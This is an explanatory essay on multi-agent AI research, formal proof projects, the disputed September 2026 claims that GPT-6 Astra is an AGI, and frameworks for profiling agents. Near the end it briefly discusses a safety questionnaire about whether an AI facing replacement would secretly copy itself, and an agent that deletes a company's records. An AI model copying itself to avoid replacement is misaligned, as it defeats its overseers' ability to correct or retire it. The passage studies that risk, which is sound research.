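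ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, since it provides all the necessary information and treats every company's model alike. OpenAI thinks testers should run models the way its products do. Both scores seem useful to me. The standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what to remember, while the adapter gives a better idea of what people can get the model to do. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, but that doesn't settle whether it is an AGI.

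Scores also depend on the model. Astra scored higher with the standard harness than GPT-5.6 Sol did with OpenAI's improved one. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different sets of games, but it suggests that the model itself had improved a lot.

The best models now score close to 100% on the test. ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to 20 November 2026, gives 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't specify the harness, but its score of 99.95% for GPT-6 fits only a run with the provider adapter. Some other recent models still do badly, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

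### When a team does better than one agent

The effect of adding more agents is hard to test fairly. A team usually makes more calls to a model than a single agent does, so it may do better simply because it uses more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They compared 260 combinations of model, task and type of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

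The teams came in four types. In some, agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In others, a coordinator assigned and checked the work, or the agents talked directly to one another, or both. The results depended heavily on the task:

- On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent.
- On web research, agents that talked directly to one another scored 9.2% higher.
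- On planning in a game, every type of team did worse, by between 39% and 70%.

These are relative changes. If a single agent completed 35 of 100 tasks, a gain of 80.8% would raise the total to about 63, and a loss of 70% would lower it to 10 or 11.

An analyst can look up a company's revenue while a colleague looks up its debts, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. Planning is different because each step changes what is possible later. If three cooks are making different dishes from the same six eggs, each has to know how many eggs the others have used. A single agent can see the whole plan, while a team has to share it through messages, which leave things out. Reading and writing the messages also uses part of a fixed budget, leaving each agent less for the task. Kim and colleagues call this the coordination tax.

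Mistakes can also spread. Compared with a single agent, agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4. The coordinator caught some mistakes before they reached the final result.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already complete about 45% of the tasks. This isn't a firm rule, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, and a success rate depends on how hard the test is. The model was better at predicting which type of team would do best, and was right for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it.

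### What agents can learn by talking

Many studies have reported that groups of models give better answers after a debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, argues that most of these studies make an unfair comparison, because they compare a group with one attempt by one model. A fairer comparison would let the single model make several independent attempts and take a vote.

In one of the nine studies in his audit, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test. A debate between five agents was right 71.5% of the time, but a simple vote on their first answers, before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time. The improvement came from having five answers, and the discussion reduced that gain.

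The vote also used much less compute. Suppose five agents each answer once, read the other four answers, and answer again. If an answer is about as long as the question, this takes as much compute as 20 independent attempts, because the agents read so much of one another's work.

In the audit, teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than single models given several attempts or an equal budget. Teams did worse on average in eight studies and better in one, which used a different kind of comparison. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, debate did slightly worse than voting on a test of general knowledge and reasoning with the same budget.

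He also gives a theoretical reason to expect little from these discussions. Let Y be the right answer, X_shared the information that every agent has, and X₁, …, X_K any extra information that individual agents have. If

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0

then the agents' extra information reveals nothing about the answer to someone who already has the shared information. Everything the agents write comes from what they were given, plus random chance, so their conversation can't reveal anything more either. If three doctors look at the same scan and have the same training, for example, an ideal reasoner who had seen the scan and had that training would learn nothing about the patient by listening to them.

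Real doctors and models aren't ideal reasoners, though. One might notice something that the others missed in a scan they had all seen. The theorem therefore doesn't show that discussion is useless or that voting is better, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says so. It also assumes that agents can't get new information by running a program or looking something up. It does show that discussion between agents with the same information can only help by making better use of that information. Spending the same money on more attempts or longer reasoning might do this just as well.

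Discussion can hurt when agents give in to one another. Suppose that in each round, an agent with the wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of being talked out of it. If half the agents start out right, 60% will be right after one round, on average. If 90% start out right, only 84% will be. In this model, discussion helps if fewer than 75% start out right and hurts if more do. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found that teams helped less when single agents were already good.

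### When each agent has part of the evidence

The theorem does not rule out gains from teams whose members know different things. Suppose three agents each see a different fair coin toss and must work out whether the number of heads is odd. The answer depends on all three tosses, and knowing only two gives no information about it, so the agents have to communicate.

In practice, models have been surprisingly bad at this. Liu, Yang and colleagues (*SILO-BENCH*, 2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks between 2 and 100 agents and let them decide how to share it. Every agent had to end up with the right answer. The easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, only required one agent to collect a result from each of the others. The hardest, such as sorting all the numbers, could require every agent to hear from every other.

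DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, had an average success rate of 36.9%. Its rate was 62% on the easiest tasks and 12% on the hardest, where it never succeeded with 50 or more agents. Liu and colleagues also gave single agents all the data, to check that the tasks themselves weren't the problem. With another model, GPT-OSS-120B, splitting the data between two agents lowered the success rate by 15% to 49% relative to a single agent.

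The agents talked to one another, often in sensible patterns, but they mostly failed when they had to combine what they had heard. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% on a measure that gives partial credit, well above its success rate. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with divided evidence, agents that debated scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

These results count against the idea that a network of agents becomes more capable just by getting larger. But all three models tested in Silo-Bench date from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. Silo-Bench also requires every agent to give the full answer, which is stricter than what most real work requires.

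### Large teams that worked

The best evidence for teams of agents comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of that proof into Lean in 11 days, so that a computer could check every step. Anthropic reports that the Lean version has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

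The agents produced about six billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, which is a guess at a typical speed, a single agent would have needed almost two years to write that much.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents used it to see which statements still needed a proof and to search for results they could reuse.

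According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. They also corrected one another's reasoning. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's planned argument, and the second checked the point, agreed and dropped the plan.

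In October, the company Axiom Math finished an even larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, and one of those problems led to a new theorem.

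Neither project was a controlled experiment, since nobody gave a single agent the same budget and more time. Both mostly checked mathematics that people had already done. Kevin Buzzard leads a project to do the same job with human mathematicians. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what this kind of translation can now achieve. Still, these teams avoided the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw with 50 agents.

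### Why proofs suit teams

The main reason is that mathematicians can divide a proof into pieces that need very little communication. To use a theorem, you need to know exactly what it states, but not its proof. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this by storing statements and proofs separately. Once an agent has posted a statement, nobody can change it. Another agent can then use it in a larger proof, even if a third is still trying to prove it. The agents need little coordination because one precise sentence contains everything the others need.

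Without this separation, agents may edit the same files. A change by one can then break another's work, and Lean has to recheck everything that depends on the change.

Automatic checking is just as important. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, there would be only about a 5% chance that all of them were sound. Lean rejects an invalid proof immediately, so the mistake wastes some time but doesn't spread to the theorems that depend on it.

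A reliable checker also makes rare successes useful. If an agent has a 10% chance of proving a statement on each independent attempt, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and Lean will verify any proof that works. Voting would not help here, because most attempts are wrong.

This also explains how the agents could benefit from sharing results even though they had much the same information. An ideal reasoner could work out for itself that a theorem follows from the axioms, but a real agent might need days to do so, and a checked proof saves it that work. In the debates that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi criticises, an agent that hears a different answer often has no such check to help it decide whether to believe it.

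Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of other AI-written work in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. Their solution is to have people check the main goal, the definitions and a few milestones, and leave the rest to the agents. If a minor statement along the way is badly worded, it may be useless, but it can't make a false theorem pass. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard library.

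Even proofs can be divided only so far, because some theorems depend on others. A team led from Tsinghua University worked on parts of the classification of finite simple groups before Axiom finished the whole. The journalist 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that one of the Tsinghua-led team's proofs contained 30,298 mathematical statements and that its longest chain of dependence had 458 steps. If every step took the same time, an unlimited number of agents could finish at most about 66 times faster than one. The team ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes one at a time when they could affect the whole project. It worked 4.2 times faster than without parallel work.

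Someone also has to decide how to divide the work. For both large proofs, much of this came from human mathematicians. Claude followed a published account of Wiles's argument, and Axiom gave its agents an initial plan, which is public on the project's website (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the work was split into 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks.

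Most work is harder to divide and check than this. Software is in the middle. Programmers can split a large program into parts and test each one, but tests miss some mistakes, and parts that work separately can fail together. If a team of agents had to reorganise a hospital, a change to the operating schedule would affect the wards, the staff rota and the ambulances. It might take months to find out whether the plan had worked, and people might still disagree.

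## Had AGI arrived when industry leaders said so in September 2026?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it advertised the model's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games. Within three days, OpenAI's president had welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and the head of Nvidia had said that AGI had arrived. Whether they were right depends partly on what Astra can do and partly on what they meant by "AGI".

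### What Brockman and Huang said

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* notes that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing.

Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the decisive model might be the previous one, Astra or the next, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about when people will start using the term, and it could come true even if they all mean different things by it. The closest he came to a criterion was that a system should be able to learn and adapt to what its user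 needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself, though many critics disagree.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra, who had called its home town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he gave no argument that readers could assess.

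Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, as reported in Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts two earlier declarations, and reports that in March Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post didn't mention that test. A technology analyst told Roytburg that Astra might be able to build such a company in theory, but that this was hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent alone, had done it. If AGI had been achieved in March, it's hard to see how it could arrive in September unless Huang had changed the definition.

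### What the AGI Society found

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal in the field, published a review of both claims, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It concluded that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which the article gives as "systems generally smarter than humans". The charter actually refers to economically valuable work, and neither wording is a test.

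Since researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI, the society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests. Turing's imitation game requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace test requires it to produce something its designers can't explain from its design. For both, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, which is probably good enough for the imitation game. The Lovelace test is a poor test of language models, because their developers can't fully explain how the models produce even an ordinary sentence.

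Most of the society's evidence about Astra itself is benchmark scores that OpenAI reported. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. On two other tests of agents, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, it scored 57.9% and 41.4%. These percentages don't show whether Astra matches people, who might score higher or lower on the same tasks.

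Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed parts of general intelligence. The society's list includes the coffee test, where a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and the robot student test, where a machine must complete a university degree. The coffee test requires a body, and the student test would take years, while Astra had been out for a week.

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. The society points out that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then helped to formalize and verify it. The solution is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but producing the proof doesn't count as one of Astra's abilities. People often miss this distinction when they list what "AI" can now do.

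Suppose a company has two models that each do six out of ten tasks, with only two tasks in common. The company can truthfully say that its models do all ten, although neither model does all ten alone. If the company sells a service that sends each task to the right model, the service might deserve credit for all ten, but then the claim of AGI should be about the service.

The same mistake can count against a model. Roytburg quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who said "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from one music service to another, and had to supervise it for three hours. Because he was using GPT-5.6, his experience is weak evidence about Astra.

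### How good the evidence is

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a Fortune journalist compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers found hardly any details of how OpenAI had measured the rate. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup.

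Many news outlets also compared Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score, from the harness that preserves its reasoning, with the previous model GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the standard harness. Astra still did far better when both used the standard harness. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness that Nvidia built. If a near-perfect score with a good enough harness made a system an AGI, Claude Opus 5 with Nvidia's harness would qualify too.

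The evaluation company Artificial Analysis found a much smaller change. Astra scored 61 on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra gained about 80 Elo points on long office tasks but lost about as many on another test weighted by economic value. Under the usual Elo formula, an 80-point lead means winning about 61% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra also got worse at banking support and scientific programming.

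Another independent test, described in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026), used 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Astra, running in the Codex harness with no hints from people, got 98% of the answers right at an average cost of under $3 a problem. Few physicists could do that outside their own specialties. But the problems had definite answers, and somebody else had already decided they were worth solving.

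### People who think AGI came earlier

Musser describes a 2023 essay, published years before Huang's claim, in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

Developers train a language model on the single task of predicting the next word, which can require knowledge of the world. For example, continuing "She left the ice cream in the sun, so it" requires some knowledge of ice cream. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities.

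People don't seem to work this way. Someone who loses the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. This seems a fair answer, since the medical evidence concerns how human brains are organised. His only test is breadth, so the fact that early models did many things badly doesn't count against his view.

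In a 2026 comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks also argued that AI already had general intelligence. They pointed out that no person is perfect or an expert in everything, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine. This argument works well against critics who cite isolated mistakes, but less well against those who say that models can't learn a job over months, because ordinary people can do this.

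### People who think something is missing

Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster. This is a rather weak objection, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would meet almost any definition based on human ability. His other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is more serious but harder to test.

Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips, is far from the compact, quick learner that Bach has in mind. But Bach's system would be more impressive than a person, so someone can agree that Astra falls short of it and still call Astra an AGI.

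Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such failure would only refute a claim about *all* human abilities, and Google DeepMind's definition of AGI requires *most* of them.

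ARC Prize, whose test produced the most quoted number, declined to call Astra an AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had already warned when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also admits that it wrongly expected machines to keep needing more moves than people to learn a new game. Astra needed about half as many as people did, on average.

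### The ten tasks

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus referred to ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality:

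1. Follow a new film, including the jokes and the plot twists.
2. Answer questions about a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without making up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
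8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. Engineers can't use a completely separate system for each task, but they may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The bet runs until the end of 2027, and a panel of judges will decide it.

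The last task now looks achievable, since agents have translated much longer proofs than the bet requires. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that the fourth is achievable too, although "almost any new video game" covers a lot more than small puzzles on a grid. Writing the biographies and legal briefs requires reliability. If a model invents 1% of the cases it cites, a brief with 20 citations has about an 18% chance of containing at least one invented case.

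Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write the definition based on a well-educated adult and then shifting the debate to tasks that look more like superintelligence. The charge is only partly right, because Marcus and Brundage published their list of tasks 20 months before Astra came out, and before that definition existed, so Marcus didn't invent the list to exclude Astra. But the tasks are demanding. By Marcus and Brundage's own count, ordinary adults could do four of them, two need experts, and four test the limits of the most proficient people. Someone who could do only the first six would fail.

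Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that a system is general, but not that fewer would show it isn't. So the list can't refute Huang, though it gives an example of the kind of evidence he could have offered.

### The verdict under each definition

| Definition or test | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, including ones without direct training | Language models had this by 2023 | Met years earlier |
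| Imitation game | Passing for a person in conversation | Results from earlier GPT models | Probably met earlier |
| Huang in March 2026 | Creating a $1 billion company | No such company | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Excellent at mathematics and physics, mixed on office work, no physical work of its own | Probably not met |
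| Google DeepMind | Matching people at most cognitive tasks | Very strong on many tests, but nobody has agreed on the list of tasks | Arguable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in ten domains, including long-term memory | Strong in several domains, but notes don't count as memory | Probably not met |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Fewer moves than people in most levels of one set of games | Not shown |
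| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of the ten tasks | Good evidence on perhaps two | Not shown |
| Walsh | Matching all human cognitive abilities | With its standard harness, Astra failed parts of games that people can solve | Almost certainly not met |
| Bach | Learning better than people from much less | A very large training run | Not met |

None of these definitions gives a clear reason to date AGI to September 2026. Under the most generous ones, AGI arrived years earlier, and most of the others had not been met or properly tested. Google DeepMind's definition probably offers the best case for Astra in particular, but a supporter would have to show that Astra met the standard of "most cognitive tasks" and the previous model didn't. That would be difficult because the two models were level on Artificial Analysis's index.

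### Which disagreements are about facts

Two people disagree about facts if a complete record of how Astra would do at every task, with every harness, would settle their dispute. If it wouldn't, they disagree about words. Agüera y Arcas and Bach would probably still disagree after seeing the record, because Agüera y Arcas is asking how many kinds of thing a system can attempt and Bach is asking how efficiently it learns. Whether AGI has to include physical work and whether to judge the model alone or with its harness are also questions about words.

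Other disagreements would disappear. Marcus suspects that Astra does best where a computer can check the answer, and that it will have many problems with open-ended work in the real world. Brockman thinks that written notes go "unreasonably far" as a substitute for a model that keeps learning. People can test both claims by giving Astra real jobs and watching the results for several months. Goertzel's creative spark is also partly a factual matter, if he can say in advance what would count as one.

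Walsh's bet is the easiest to settle. If someone finds a simple task that eight-year-olds can do and Astra can't, Walsh will be right about Astra, but the finding will give Agüera y Arcas no reason to change his mind.

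## What does calling an agent "AGI" tell us, and what does it hide?

Suppose everyone agreed to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. An office manager who wanted help with invoices would learn that Astra does more than one kind of job, can probably make a decent attempt at work nobody planned for, and has been judged to compare well with people. The manager still wouldn't know whether Astra can read a smudged receipt, how often it misreads the same one, whether it asks before paying a bill, or what it does when a payment fails.

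Other labels leave a lot out too. Someone called a "doctor" has passed certain exams but may not be able to set a broken wrist. There is no agreed exam for AGI, so what a listener learns from the label depends on the speaker's definition.

### Definitions that have come apart

Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of many related ideas. She accepts fuzzy concepts in general, since people manage with ones like love and justice, but she thinks this one has become a problem as AI has come closer to it. In the early 2000s, when a typical AI system filtered spam, "AGI" pointed listeners in roughly the same direction, whichever definition they had in mind. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term no longer points everyone the same way.

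Toner imagines three people who all say "AGI". One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with some tools. Another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. Public claims about AGI have varied similarly. By her count, serious people said that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least ten years away.

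She thinks the term stopped being useful in 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly both general in some sense and below human level in most ways. She advises naming the particular change you have in mind, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, AI that adapts as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These changes would have very different consequences, and an AI that does all AI research could still depend on people for its chips.

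Togelius thinks nobody can define AGI. He asks what would count as thinking, and his candidates include tying your shoelaces, making a carbonara, being a good friend and proving the Riemann hypothesis. Knowing that an AI could prove the hypothesis would not help us predict whether it could make a carbonara. He also asks whether an AGI would have to be bad at the things people are bad at.

Togelius calls the term "AGI" lazy because people who use it avoid specifying which abilities they mean. He calls it misleading partly because it suggests that a single quantity crosses a line on a particular day. Shane Legg, who proposed the term, also accepts that AGI is very hard to define and might be better seen as a spectrum. Togelius considers that a reason to drop the word.

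His claim is too strong, because plenty of people have defined AGI, some of them precisely. But his arguments do show that no single definition covers everything people use the term for. They also suggest that anyone who uses "AGI" in an argument should replace it with a more precise term, and expect the argument to change. For example, someone might argue, "This agent is an AGI, so it can run our accounts department." If "an AGI" becomes "an agent that matches people on most mental tasks", the conclusion no longer follows, because accounting might not be one of those tasks.

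### Easy questions that trip up strong models

Toner argues that the definitions have diverged because AI abilities are uneven. Some of the best evidence of this comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one AI model had answered incorrectly. In one, the model is given a picture and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

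The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. From the results, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
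|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 tries right only 86% of the time on average. Some drop is inevitable with 16 chances to fail. If GPT-6 Astra's errors were equally likely on every try, it would get all 16 right 59% of the time. It did much better than that, so its errors must cluster on certain questions.

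Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Users can learn not to give an agent the kind of question it always gets wrong, but occasional errors are much harder to plan for.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. People showed nearly the opposite pattern, doing best on questions about pictures and worst on those involving arithmetic or following rules, where the models did best. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-try score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

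None of this shows that the models are less reliable than people. People without calculators or other aids got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, which is worse than the best models, and they weren't tested over 16 tries. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that models had failed, so the models' error rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

The results do show that what we know about people is a poor guide to AI. If a colleague can prove difficult theorems, you can safely assume that they can count the mugs on a table. You would have to check whether an AI that can prove the same theorems can also count the mugs, and someone who has heard that it is an AGI may not think to check.

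### The model, the agent or the network?

Kelly and colleagues tested models without a harness so that the results would reflect the models alone. An agent that could zoom in on part of a picture might do better. Before people can decide whether a system is an AGI, they have to decide whether the system is the model, the model in its harness, or a network of agents. This choice can change the answer a great deal, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

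Building an agent around a model affects behaviour as well as ability. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) list four differences between a bare model and an agent built on it: the information it receives, the actions available to it, how it interacts with its surroundings, and how it processes information internally.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a questionnaire in which a model is told that its company will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working at the company would have to infer that it will be replaced from lunch plans, office chat and an email about a new version, and it might actually be able to copy itself. The model's answer is therefore weak evidence about what the agent would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that researchers would still have to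 find out by experiment how weak it is.

Networks of agents make it harder to assign responsibility. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), based on early access to the model, reports that Astra can direct other agents, including ones that run on other models. If Astra gives part of a job to another company's model and the job goes badly, it isn't obvious who should answer for the mistake, because OpenAI trains Astra but a customer may choose the harness, the permissions and the other agents.

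For someone who uses or oversees an agent, the sensible unit to consider is the whole system that acts, including the model, harness, tools and permissions. Adding a tool or a memory can change what an agent can do even if the model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, but they don't have a general answer. Still, a manager who has approved an agent that can read the company's bank statements has not approved a version that can also make payments.

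### Describing an agent by a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose replacing a single label with a profile, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. It has four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5:

- autonomy, or how far the agent acts without outside direction
- efficacy, or how much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter
- goal complexity, from one simple aim to many competing ones that the agent has to break down and balance
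- generality, from a single task to every kind of mental task people do

They rated four systems, all now old:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is less general than either language model, but it needs the closest supervision of the four because it can run people over. A ranking of these systems by closeness to AGI would probably put the car below ChatGPT-3.5.

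Each dimension affects a different decision. An agent with high autonomy may need constant monitoring and a way for people to take over. High efficacy calls for stricter safety requirements before anyone uses the agent. Complex goals make it harder to check whether the agent did what its user wanted, and rules written for one industry won't be enough for an agent with high generality.

The efficacy scale covers simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where the agent affects the world only through people. An agent that logs into a company's server and deletes its records fits none of these, because the harm is real but the agent neither acts through a person nor moves physically. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scale as initial guidance that needs refinement.

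Scales of autonomy also conflict. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by who controls what. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, chooses tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code.

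Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the highest level of autonomy, because people face greater risks as they give up control. An ordinary coding agent seems to qualify for that level because it writes and runs code. But they also require that the agent go beyond preset limits, which would exclude one that can't leave a single folder. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably rate such an agent 3 or 4 on their autonomy scale, depending on how often it needs a person's decision. Calling an agent "highly autonomous" therefore isn't very informative unless you specify the scale.

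### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. To find the 50% time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

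In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) puts recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a human working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. The increase from o3 to Astra is consistent with that rate. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about 4.4 doublings, and Astra came out less than 17 months after METR published o3's result, so horizons doubled about every 3.7 months.

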